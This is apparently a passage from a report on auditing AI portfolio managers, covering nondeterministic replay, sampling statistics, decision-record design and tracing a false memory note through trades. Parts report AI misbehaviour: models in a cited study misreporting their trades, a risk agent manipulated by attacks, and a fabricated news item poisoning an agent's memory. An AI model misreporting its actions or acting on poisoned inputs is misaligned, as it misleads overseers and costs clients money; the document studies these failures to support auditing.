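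The same method could separate the effect of a secret change from the normal results of a strategy. A reviewer at Two Sigma could run a model twice on one day's data, once with the approved parameters and once with the altered ones, and compare the resulting trades. Repeating this for every day of the alleged scheme would give an estimate of what the changes cost clients.

A program's inputs matter as much as its code and settings. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster drill with test data, and one of its desks mistakenly kept using that data when trading began on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Someone who reran the desk's program with the correct market data might have seen it work correctly and wrongly concluded that the software had nothing to do with the loss.

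The saved version also has to be the one that was running. A firm's central code library usually contains the approved software. If an investigator had taken Knight's new router code from such a library, it would have matched the software on only seven of the eight servers, and they would have needed a copy of the software on the eighth to reproduce the failure.

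## Does an AI model make the same decision when it is run again?

An AI model often makes the same decision when it is run again, but it may take different steps to reach it, and sometimes the decision changes too. Investigators could have reproduced Knight's failure by loading the eighth server's software and sending it the same order. The same method may not reproduce an AI manager's decision, even if the fund has kept the model, the prompt and all the data the model read.

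Suppose the AI manager sells all 100,000 of its Northgate Rail shares six weeks after buying them, on a morning when its news feed carries the headline "Regulator opens inquiry into Northgate track safety". The share price soon recovers, and the pension fund wants to know whether the manager would have sold without the headline. A reviewer can run the model again, but needs to know why its decision might differ between runs before drawing conclusions.

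### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. If "sell" has a probability of 60 percent and "hold" has 40 percent, the model will choose "sell" in about six runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the output should be the same every time.

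In practice it still varies, because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with two lines of code:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20   gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)   gives 0.1
```

In exact arithmetic the two sums are equal, but the computer keeps only about 16 digits of each number. Since 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, adding 0.1 to it changes nothing. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. A model does a huge number of additions for each token, and changing their order can change the last digits of a score.

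The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions in the fastest way for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone on the chip, two processors each add a pair and then combine the results, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). When it shares the chip with three others, one processor adds its four numbers in sequence. So the AI manager's scores depend very slightly on how many other customers were using the server that morning, which the fund has no record of.

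Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

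Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied, which is rare. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single change can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again on a busy server. In most cases, the two outputs had hundreds of matching tokens before the first difference and hardly any after it.

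A trading agent's decisions can diverge in the same way, because each trade changes the portfolio the agent sees next. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) ran several models five times each on a Bitcoin trading task with identical settings and describes how one early difference can lead to a very different financial result.

Tools that return live data are another source of variation, so the reviewer should give the AI manager the saved search results. But the model may search for something it didn't look up the first time, in which case there is no saved result. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends setting a rule for such requests in advance. If the vendor has updated the model without notice, the rerun tests a different model from the one that made the original decision.

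### Making a model repeat itself

Deterministic inference, in which a model always gives the same output for the same input, is slower than normal inference. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers in its normal mode and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. An improved routine cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and reports that deterministic inference slows SGLang, a widely used program for running models, by 34 percent on average. SGLang also lets the user supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so a model can choose its tokens at random and still give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt and seed.

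Gond and colleagues found that one request that needs determinism can slow down all the others on a server. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic. Their system generates text quickly, then rechecks only the requests that need determinism, in fixed-size blocks. If it finds a difference, it goes back to the last matching token. Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy entries, which gave 15 to 324 percent more throughput than the fixed-order routines.

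These costs matter a lot to a company that serves millions of users, but much less to a fund. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a live AI investing system whose 1,632 logged model calls cost $455, or about $4.40 per trading day. A public fund could easily afford double that. Controlling how the model runs is harder, because the fund has to run it itself or find a vendor that will guarantee these conditions.

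Traders who run their own model can get it to repeat its replies almost every time. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) tested trading agents on a locally run model in deterministic mode at a temperature of zero. Identical prompts got identical replies in over 99.8 percent of calls, even in runs weeks apart.

Switching on a deterministic mode does not guarantee that a model will produce identical scores when it is run again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference as producing scores that are identical to the last bit from the same model, set-up, prompt and random state, however the server schedules its work. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. With a Llama model, vLLM passed every test. With a Gemma model, both programs failed some tests of every kind, including tests that only changed the batch. Different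 scores don't always lead to different text, so a replay might still have reproduced the text exactly. Qin and colleagues then built a program and proved mathematically that it meets their definition. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantee that a system will repeat its results holds only for the same hardware, software version and number format. To reproduce the Northgate sale exactly four years later, an auditor would need the same kind of chip, the same software and the model's weights. If the chip or software is different, the auditor can't simply rerun the model once and check for an exact match, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. The check has to tolerate small numerical differences.

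### Four kinds of replay

People use "replay" for at least four procedures, which prove different things.

| Procedure | What the reviewer does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Feeds the model's saved replies through the surrounding software, without running the model | Whether the software turned those replies into the right order | Whether the model would give those replies again |
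| Exact re-execution | Runs the same model with the same inputs, seed and set-up | Whether the recorded model and inputs produce the recorded output | Whether the decision was typical |
| Repeated sampling | Runs the model many times on the same inputs with new random draws | How often the decision recurs | Which input led to it |
| Counterfactual replay | Changes one input and runs the model many times again | How much that input affects the chance of the decision | Whether it was decisive on the day |

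Playback is the method that requires the fewest resources, and it finds ordinary software faults. If the AI manager wrote "sell half the holding" and the fund's software sold all of it, playback would reproduce the error every time, without the vendor's help.

If an exact re-execution reproduces a long output, that is strong evidence that the record is genuine. A different model or prompt would be very unlikely to produce the same thousand tokens, though it could easily produce the single word "sell". A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a falsified record or just a different chip. A match also doesn't show how likely the model was to make that decision. If the manager had only a 3 percent chance of selling Northgate that morning but did sell, a rerun with the same seed would still sell every time.

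Sampling the decision repeatedly would expose that fluke, because the manager would keep the shares in about 97 runs out of 100. The reviewer has to decide beforehand what counts as the same decision. Selling 90,000 shares instead of 100,000 is probably the same decision, while selling 5,000 probably isn't. *Governed Self-Evolution* compares which holdings the manager added, dropped or resized.

### How often do financial agents repeat themselves?

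Raffi Khatchadourian has published two studies of whether AI models make the same decision when run again. Surveys still quote figures from an old version of the first, *Replayable Financial Agents*. Ren and colleagues, for example, cite more than 4,700 runs in which frontier models were 50 to 96 percent repeatable. The current version of the study covers 2,957 runs and omits a portfolio task whose totals and labels were inconsistent.

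The two remaining tasks have 50 invented cases each. In one, the agent reviews an alert about a suspicious transaction and decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the other, it deals with an error in financial data by fixing the record, quarantining it or escalating the problem. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times on each case and the local ones eight times.

On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84 percent of cases, but used its tools in the same sequence on only 26 percent. In a case with a negative trade price, it chose quarantine all three times, but only one run called the tool that refers the problem to a person. By contrast, on three of the transaction alerts, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small local model, repeated both its decision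 and its tool sequence on all 50 alerts.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recorded more about each run, including the agent's requests to each tool and the results. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran three times on each of 100 cases on 23 July 2026, and 570 of the 600 runs were usable.

| What the comparison covers | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
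| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Full path, with inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, all three Claude Sonnet 5 runs used the same four tools in the same order and chose to escalate. But one run worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar problems. Some of the other differences between runs are harmless, because the comparison also counts a reworded explanation as a new path.

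The difference between 84 and 94 percent does not show that agents improved between the two studies, because the studies measure agreement differently. The 84 percent is the share of cases on which every run agreed. *DFAH-Bench* calculates the share of runs that gave the most common answer for each case, then averages it over the cases, so a two-to-one split scores 67 percent where the older measure gives zero. By this method, Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored 94.7 percent on the same data task, about the same as its successor. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33 percent, so 45 percent for full paths is close to the minimum.

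The two studies are limited evidence about an AI manager. The cases and tools are synthetic, none of the agents bought or sold anything, and no independent expert has judged which differences would matter financially. In some older runs, the software filled in a default decision when it couldn't read the model's answer, and didn't record doing so. The logs for the older Claude runs also list the temperature as zero, although the requests never set it. An auditor who relied on those logs would have replayed the decisions under the wrong settings.

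Agents that choose trades may vary more. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) replayed situations from live trading three times each at a temperature of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed what it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35 percent of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90 to 95 percent. The test did not let the models stay out of the market, which probably increased the variation. More than one trade may suit a strategy, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake. In a related test on 416 situations, the study could not measure any difference in decision quality between the models.

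Research conclusions also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three frontier models analysed simulated data and answered three yes-or-no questions. Repeated runs on the same data gave the same three answers for 70 to 85 percent of samples, depending on the model and the data.

### When every run agrees and the record is still wrong

Records of repeated runs can agree perfectly even when they are incomplete. In September 2026, Khatchadourian tested this in 48 runs with two small local models that compared account figures. The models behaved identically every time they repeated a case, so agreement was perfect. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every record and, in another version, deleted every tool call. Agreement stayed perfect in both versions because the damaged records still matched one another.

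A check of the records' format also passed. A check for the tools that the task required found the deletions in half of the runs, but missed them where the tools were optional. Only a comparison with a second log, written as each tool finished, found every deletion. Both logs came from the same software, so an action that neither captured would have gone unnoticed.

An accurate record can also show a model making the same mistake in every run. One of the models had to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more, but in all three runs it chose to investigate a difference of 2,000 cents instead of escalating it.

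An auditor who chooses between AI systems on consistency alone may pick the less accurate one. In *DFAH-Bench*, two systems checked whether a banking assistant's proposed actions complied with written rules. One repeated its verdicts 98.7 percent of the time, but they matched the rules in only 54.5 percent of tests. The other repeated its verdicts 93.1 percent of the time, and they matched the rules in 82.6 percent of tests.

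### How many runs are enough?

Agreement also depends on how many times the reviewer runs the model. Suppose the AI manager makes one decision 90 percent of the time and the opposite decision 10 percent of the time. The chance that all runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 percent, for three runs and 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43 percent, for eight. The manager is equally reliable in both tests but looks much worse in the longer one. *Replayable Financial Agents* reports three runs per case for hosted models and eight for local ones, so comparing their agreement rates directly is unfair.

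If the manager sells in every replay of the Northgate decision, the reviewer still has to estimate how often the manager would really have sold. The last column below gives the lowest rate that is reasonably consistent with that result. A manager with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of selling in every replay.

| Replays | Chance that all agree, for a 90% decision | Lowest plausible rate if every replay sells |
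|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 37% |
| 8 | 43% | 69% |
| 20 | 12% | 86% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 97% |

Three matching replays are therefore weak evidence. The manager might sell only slightly more than a third of the time, in which case the fund lost money on a decision the manager usually wouldn't make.

The calculation assumes each run is independent. If a model provider cached the first answer and returned it each time, a hundred replays would provide no more information than one. *DFAH-Bench* lists possible but unverified caching by model providers as one of its limitations.

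### The sale with and without the headline

To find out whether the headline mattered, the reviewer runs the AI manager 100 times on the saved inputs from that morning and 100 times on the same inputs without the headline. Suppose the AI manager sells Northgate in 84 of the runs with the headline and 31 of the runs without it.

The difference is 53 percentage points. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

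1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) = 0.116,

or about 12 points. The headline therefore raised the chance of a sale by somewhere between 41 and 65 points, far too much to put down to luck. With only ten runs of each kind and results of eight and three, the margin would be about 38 points, and the headline's effect could have been anything from modest to overwhelming. At the average cost per call in *Governed Self-Evolution*, about 28 cents, all 200 runs would cost $56 if each needed only one call.

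The reviewer needed the runs with the headline still in place because the manager holds the shares 16 percent of the time even then. A single run without the headline in which it held them would have proved little. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing agents' failures, calls for the same baseline, in which the agent decides again with nothing changed.

The reviewer doesn't always have to start from the beginning. If the manager had already done ten other lookups when it read the headline, the reviewer can keep those as recorded and rerun only what followed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents that the agent found, reruns the agent from that point, and attributes any later change to the missing document. If the agent can behave differently in identical runs, this attribution is safe only after comparing many runs with the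 document to many without it.

The 53-point difference measures the manager's general tendency, but the fund wants to know about one sale. It can partly answer that from the same numbers. Imagine 100 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair use the same random draws, but only one includes the headline. At most 31 of the 84 sales with the headline could also have happened without it, so the headline was decisive in at least 53 of the 84, or 63 percent. The manager held the shares in only 16 of the runs with the headline, so at least 15 of the 31 sales without it must belong to pairs in which the manager sold both times. The headline was therefore decisive in at most 69 of the 84 sales, or 82 percent.

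If a civil court asked whether the headline more likely than not made the difference, the answer would be a tentative yes, because sampling error could lower the 63 percent to about 50. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same proportions, sampling error could lower it only to about 59 percent.

A fund that had saved its random draws could test the original run directly. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays an agent with an edited prompt and the original draws. The software adds a random number to each option's score and picks the highest total. Suppose that in the original run "sell" had a score of 2.0 and a draw of 0.3, while "hold" had a score of 1.5 and a draw of 0.6, so "sell" won by 2.3 to 2.1. If removing the headline cuts the score for "sell" to 1.2 and changes nothing else, "hold" wins by 2.1 to 1.5, and the headline was decisive in that run. This works best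 for short answers, because after the first changed word the same random numbers apply to a different text. The fund's records don't include the market's randomness, so the fund could only estimate any later effects on prices.

Removing an input can also change more than the reviewer intended. In *DFAH-Bench*, an AI checker that could read the banking assistant's reasons approved a customer referral after the offer had expired in 18 of 20 tests. When it couldn't read them, it approved the referral in 1 of 20. Removing the reasons also made the input shorter, so the test can't show which change mattered. For Northgate, the reviewer could replace the headline with an irrelevant one of similar length. They should also search the other inputs for the same news. If two articles mentioned the inquiry, removing just one might not change the decision, even though the inquiry caused the sale.

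### Identical output or a known distribution?

There is a good case for requiring a rerun to produce identical output. An exact match gives auditors a clear test of whether the records are genuine, and the test is hard to pass by accident. If a fund only has to show that its AI manager usually behaves in a certain way, it can dismiss any awkward decision as chance, or rerun the model until it gets results it likes. Fixed-rule programs already meet the stricter standard if the firm has kept the code and inputs, and an AI manager can come close with a fixed seed and a deterministic server.

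Reproducing an AI portfolio manager's decision exactly can make it look more reliable than it is. An auditor assessing the manager's judgement needs to know how often it would have sold across repeated runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing models to be deterministic and for studying the range of their outputs. Human portfolio managers don't meet the standard of exact reproducibility either, since nobody can recreate the same morning to see whether they sell again.

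In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), a GPT model generated economic shocks for stress tests in two runs with identical prompts and data. Only 53 to 58 percent of the individual shocks were the same, but the estimated portfolio risks were almost identical. The paper concludes that claims of reproducibility should apply at the level at which results are reported. A regulator could safely rely on the range of scenarios, but not on a particular one, which might not appear in a rerun.

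By that reasoning, an auditor who examines a year of the AI manager's trading can work with distributions, while a court that examines the Northgate sale has more reason to want an exact match. A fund that runs its own model can provide both by recording the seed, reusing it for the exact rerun, and changing it for the other hundred runs. A fund that rents its model can usually provide only the distribution, and only while the vendor keeps that version available.

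## What would have to be recorded about each decision of an AI manager?

For each decision, a fund would have to record what its AI manager read, which version was running, what commands it sent to other software, what it proposed, who approved the order and what the broker confirmed. Ordinary trading systems already keep some of this. The manager's memory is the hardest part to record, because a note it saved days earlier can cause a trade, and a record of that day's news and prices would not include the note.

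### One sale, written out in full

Suppose a public fund's AI manager holds three million shares of a fictional electricity company, Eastmoor Power. On Monday 5 October 2026, the fund's news feed carries a false report that the state regulator will cut the return Eastmoor is allowed to earn. The manager saves a note about it but doesn't sell that day. On Wednesday it reads the note and sells 1.2 million shares. The following Tuesday, Eastmoor reports good profits and its share price rises to $33.10. The fund has missed a gain of about $2.3 million, and its trustees want to know why the manager sold.

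The decision record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | D-418, Wednesday 7 October 2026, 10:15:04 | Which other records belong to this sale? |
| Inputs and sources | Eastmoor price of $31.42 (price feed, 10:14:58); holding of 3,000,000 shares (custodian bank's file, 6 October); 14 news items received since Tuesday's decision, none about Eastmoor | What did the manager learn that morning? |
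| Memory read | Note M-311, written Monday 07:44: "Regulator to cut Eastmoor's allowed return from 9.5% to 7%. Negative." Source: news item N-9027 | Where did the manager get the idea? |
| Version manifest | V-62 | Which version decided? |
| Tool calls | News search for "Eastmoor regulator", last 24 hours: no results. Price impact of selling 1,200,000 shares: 0.7% | Did the manager check the story? |
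| Written reason | "The cut to Eastmoor's return is not yet in the price. Reduce the holding by 40%." | What reason did it give at the time? |
| Proposed order | Sell 1,200,000 shares today at $31.00 or more | Did the manager choose this amount, or did someone change it? |
| Mandate check | Policy version 18. Passed all limits. Code A2: orders over $25 million need a person's approval | Was the order allowed? |
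| Human decision | J. Okafor approved it unchanged at 10:22:40, after viewing the order and the written reason | Who could have stopped the sale, and what did they see? |
| Order sent | Parent order P-7731 to the broker, 10:22:41 | Did the broker receive the order that Okafor approved? |
| Fill | Broker's confirmation: 1,200,000 shares sold at an average of $31.18 | What did the fund sell, and for how much? |

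With these entries, a reviewer can soon see that the written reason mentions a regulator's decision but none of Wednesday's news items does. The reviewer can then use the memory field to find the source.

Several fields have to be recorded in detail. If the log kept only tool names, a reviewer would see that the manager had searched the news and might assume that it had verified the story. The saved arguments show that it searched only the last 24 hours, so it could not have found Monday's item or any correction published later that day.

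The record needs to include when each input was published and when it reached the manager, because the manager can't use an article before receiving it. The fund also has to save the text as it arrived, because a saved link would no longer lead to the text if the publisher withdrew the article.

Even a complete list of inputs would omit the information the AI manager's model retained from training. The vendor's stated cutoff date is not a reliable guide to that information. Ren and colleagues report one test in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before their vendors' stated cutoff dates.

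The fund should record the order the AI manager proposed separately from the order the fund sent. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes a test system whose risk software can shrink or block a model's proposed order. The system logs the proposal, the risk report and the resulting order. In an experiment with 51 US stocks, models gave plausible reasons for buying shares that tended to rise and fall together, and the risk software cut those positions. A record of only the final orders would have made the models look more prudent than they were.

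The approval field should also include the rule that applied. *AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading agent whose rules each have a level of authorization. Depending on the level, the agent only notifies the owner, waits for approval, or trades automatically within limits. If the approval field in the Eastmoor record were empty, a reviewer would need to know the level in force to tell whether the sale needed no approval or someone had skipped a step.

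The fill can affect later decisions as well as the accounts. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) recomputed portfolios from saved decisions under new trading assumptions without rerunning the agents. This worked because those agents could not see the portfolio. The fund's AI manager can see its holdings, so if the broker had sold only 800,000 shares, the manager might have decided differently on Thursday.

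### Keeping the power to trade out of the model

The mandate check and the approval are useful evidence only if the manager can't trade without them. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a design in which the model can submit a trade request but can't execute it.

The model fills in a structured form that states the asset, the amount and the destination. Separate fixed-rule software checks the form against the mandate, the current policy and any approvals. If the form passes, the software issues a token that works once, expires soon and contains a hash of the form. The system that sends orders accepts only an order that matches the token. If someone changed 1,200,000 shares to 2,100,000 after Okafor's approval, the hash would not match and the system would reject the order. The checking software also records a reason code for its decision,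 such as A2 in the Eastmoor record.

Gong and colleagues tested three designs on 48 invented cases from treasury management, trade finance, lending and investment. All three accepted the eight valid requests.

| Design | Unauthorized actions accepted, out of 36 | Evidence fields saved, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can execute directly | 36 | 5 |
| The agent's own software checks the rules first | 20 | 7 |
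| Separate software issues a single-use token | 0 | 13 |

The 20 failures of the middle design include changes made after the check, repeated use of an old authorization and requests checked against an outdated policy.

The zero is weak evidence of how the design would perform in practice. The test used no live AI model, the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences, and a mandatory check will always block the attacks it was built for. They did not test stolen keys or a compromised control system.

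The check in this design follows fixed rules, so an auditor can rerun it years later and get the same answer, even if nobody can run the model any more. But it would not have prevented the Eastmoor sale, which was within the mandate and had a person's approval. Code A2 records only why the order needed approval, not the manager's reason for selling.

### From the false item to every order it affected

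To trace the sale back, the reviewer follows identifiers from decision D-418 to note M-311 and then to news item N-9027. The reviewer then asks the news agency for the original and learns that it never published such an article. This only works if the software attached the source's identifier when the manager wrote the note. Many memory systems save a summary, and if the summary had no source, the reviewer could trace the sale only as far as the note written on Monday at 07:44.

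Tracing forward is harder because the reviewer has to find every decision for which the manager read M-311, and also any notes the manager based on it. On Tuesday the manager had written note M-318, "Regulators are turning against utilities", which relied partly on M-311. A search for M-311 alone would miss an order for which the manager read only M-318.

The search finds four orders, all sales. But a note can be in the prompt without influencing the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, distinguishes between using an item and depending on it. Software can log use directly, but establishing dependence usually takes a replay or a similar test. So the reviewer reruns each decision 100 times with both notes and 100 times with neither.

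| Order | Notes in the prompt | Sales with the notes | Sales without them | Did it rely on the false item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: $6 million of Eastmoor bonds | M-311 | 88 | 9 | Yes |
| Wednesday: 1,200,000 Eastmoor shares | M-311 | 93 | 4 | Yes |
| Wednesday: 400,000 Pellmore Water shares | M-311, M-318 | 97 | 96 | No |
| Thursday: 150,000 Tarn Gas shares | M-318 | 71 | 22 | Probably |

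The manager sold Pellmore Water because of a takeover bid. The two notes were in the prompt only because the manager had searched its memory for anything about regulation before deciding. A reviewer who flagged every order with either note in its prompt would have blamed the false item for this sale too.

A reviewer who looked only at losing trades would make a different mistake by missing false items that didn't cause a loss. If Tarn Gas shares fell after the sale, the false item made the fund money, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which the median loss from a successful attack on a team of trading agents was zero.

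The note may also have stopped the manager from buying something, so the fund has to record decisions not to trade, which can easily outnumber the trades.

To repair the damage, the fund has to remove the false belief without destroying the evidence that the manager held it. If the manager overwrote note M-311 with a correction and the software kept only the latest text, someone reading the record would think the manager had known the truth on Wednesday. The memory store should keep every version of each note and the time of each change.

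Withdrawing M-311 and M-318 may still not be enough, because the written reason for D-418 repeats the false claim and some systems feed past decisions back to the model as memory. The reviewer should search the manager's old reasons and reports as well as its notes.

None of the trading agents that Ren and colleagues reviewed records which later decisions relied on a given belief. Researchers have measured how much harm a false memory can do, but nobody in that survey tested whether a reviewer could later find every decision it affected. A fund could test this by planting a harmless false note in a copy of its system and asking a reviewer to find the affected decisions using only the logs.

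### What existing trading agents record

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence, or signals, that reviewers of a trading agent need. They checked which of these each study in their survey recorded. From the most to the least common, the signals are:

1. stated reasoning and confidence
2. time-stamped inputs
3. model version and configuration
4. messages between agents
5. repeated evaluation as results come in
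6. changes to memory, beliefs and positions
7. links between each order and the intention or authorization behind it
8. human approvals and overrides
9. records from outside, such as a broker's
10. replays on identical inputs

Only a few studies recorded any one of the last four items, which include the approvals and broker's records that an auditor would want most. Ren and colleagues consider five signals essential for reconstructing a decision: inputs, reasoning, version, the link from order to intention, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

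Many of the studies were benchmarks or simulations that did not need an approval field. Each of the five fields appears in at least one study, so the remaining work is mostly to combine them in one system. The coding is provisional because one person did it, often from summaries of the papers. However, another survey, *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), found similar omissions. Only 47 of 80 studies that tested trading agents explained how the agents' orders turned into trades.

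*NextFund* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the systems that recorded three of the five. Eight AI models received the same prices and news, and each managed a simulated portfolio in three stock markets during the first half of 2026. In each portfolio, several AI analysts produced signals and a decision manager chose the trades. The software saved every signal and decision as it occurred, along with the prompt and the stated reason.

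These intermediate records helped explain why two models' results differed so much. In the US market in the first quarter, Kimi-K2.6 lost 2.9 percent and Qwen3.5-Flash lost 11.2 percent. On a sample of days, the two models' analysts gave the same signal 92.9 percent of the time, but over the quarter their decisions to buy, sell or hold a stock matched only 36.4 percent of the time. Kimi traded on 52 of 448 occasions and Qwen on 296. The models differed mainly in how readily they traded on similar signals, which a log of trades alone could not have shown.

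The published format for a NextFund decision has no field for the model's version or for human approval. It also has only one price field, which may hold either a reference price or the price of the trade. With only that field, a reader of the Eastmoor record could not tell the price that the manager saw ($31.42) from the price that the fund received ($31.18).

### What good records expose

In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested how many faults an audit could find when the records were good. Thirteen AI models traded ten Chinese technology stocks in simulated accounts three times a day from March to June 2026, making 3,198 decisions. For each decision, the researchers compared the model's report, its order requests, the simulator's responses and the account before and after. If a model reported buying 500 shares but its account gained only 300, the report was wrong.

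Two of the researchers, who had finance backgrounds, also judged whether the agent's reasons matched the material it cited and covered the important facts. The team had listed those facts without seeing the agents' reports. Two outside practitioners helped settle disagreements.

The agents traded at 1,070 of the decision points, and the audit found at least one gap at 781 of these, or 73 percent. A gap was either a confirmed fault or a check that the records could not settle. Most were confirmed faults, so the 73 percent figure overstates how much of the trading could not be audited. For example, the evidence checks confirmed that the agent had misused its sources or neglected an important fact at 63 percent of the trading points. At only another 3 percent, the worst result of these checks was an unsettled question.

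Some agents also misreported their trades. Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded, but the report disagreed with the account at a quarter of its trading points. A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, described its trades and its account without error but had evidence gaps in 41 of 96 trades. If this pattern continues, comparing orders with reports will find fewer faults as models improve, and auditors will depend more on the saved source material.

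Liu and colleagues ran each model only once, and their simulator filled every permitted order immediately and in full. Real accounts would probably produce more mismatches, because real orders often fill partly or late. The audit gaps also don't prove that the trades were bad investments. Removing the flagged trades raised the models' average return by 7.65 percentage points, but removing the same number at random raised it by about 4.9 points, and the difference could have been due to chance.

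### What changes when several agents decide

Many trading systems divide the work among several AI agents, such as an analyst, a trader and a risk manager. Suppose an analyst agent read the false item about Eastmoor and told the trader agent that the company's outlook was negative. The trader's record would show that message but not the item it was based on.

The fund would therefore need to keep a record for each agent. For each message, it would need to record the sender, the recipient and the identifiers of the items the message was based on. It would also need to record which agent assigned each task. If the agents vote, the fund should save each vote as well as the result.

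Without these links, it is hard to work out which agent caused a failure. On a 2025 benchmark from outside finance that Ren and colleagues cite, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failed runs and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Current models may do better. Explicit links should make the task much easier, although the survey found no test of this on trading agents.

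A risk agent's approval should be recorded in a separate field from Okafor's. In the experiment on attacks against teams of trading agents, manipulating the risk agent reversed its decision on more than 95 percent of the days when an attack was possible. A reviewer who finds that the risk agent approved an order still has to check what the agent had read.

### How far do general tracing standards go?

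A fund can record some of this in an existing format. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does, in which the record of a whole job is a trace and each timed step is a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for calls to an AI model, including calls that return a request to use a tool. Companion rules cover agents. According to a summary by the database company Greptime (2026), recent versions have added details of tool calls and a span for retrieving documents.

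OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release by 21 August, as Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. A fund that adopts them should note in each record which version it used, or a reviewer may later misread a field whose name has changed.

For the Eastmoor sale, OpenTelemetry could record the model calls, the tool calls and their times. According to Ren and colleagues, it has no standard fields for the date a piece of data applies to or the intention behind an order. The fund would have to add these itself, along with the mandate check and the broker's fill.

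A trace also shows the order of steps, which is weak evidence that an earlier step caused a later one. W3C PROV, an older web standard for describing where data came from, can express that the manager derived M-318 from M-311. But Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The Eastmoor reviewer would want to record, for example, that the news agency's archive contradicts the note.

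Engineers often save only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks, which is enough to find slow or broken software. A fund that used the same settings for its AI manager might have no record of a decision its auditors asked about.

### How much storage would it take?

If an AI manager made 50,000 decisions a day and each record took 200 kilobytes, the fund would store 10 gigabytes a day, or about 2.5 terabytes over a year of 252 trading days. Five years of records, the period that European rules require for orders, would take up 12.6 terabytes and fit on a single large hard drive. At two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge, storing one copy of the five years of records would cost about $250 a month.

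The size of each record is the least certain part of this estimate. A 200-kilobyte record holds about 200,000 characters of English text. But an agent may call its model a dozen times before it decides and send mostly the same text each time. If the fund saved every prompt in full, a record might reach 2.4 megabytes and a year's records 30 terabytes. The fund could avoid most of the extra storage by saving each news item or instruction once and putting only its hash in the records that use it. Either way, storage would cost far less than the $2.3 million that the fund missed on Eastmoor.

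Licences could be a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues publish their record formats and decision traces without the underlying market data, because suppliers' licences may forbid redistribution. A fund could have the same problem when an auditor asks to see item N-9027. It should make sure its contracts with news and data suppliers let it keep what the manager read and show it to auditors.

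## How could a reviewer tell which version of the manager decided?

A reviewer could tell which version of the manager decided only if the fund had saved a version manifest, a list of every component in force at that moment. The name of the AI model is only one entry on the list, and a fund that rents its model can't confirm even that entry. In the Eastmoor record, the version field contains V-62, the number of the manifest in force when the manager made the decision.

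### Same weights, different behaviour

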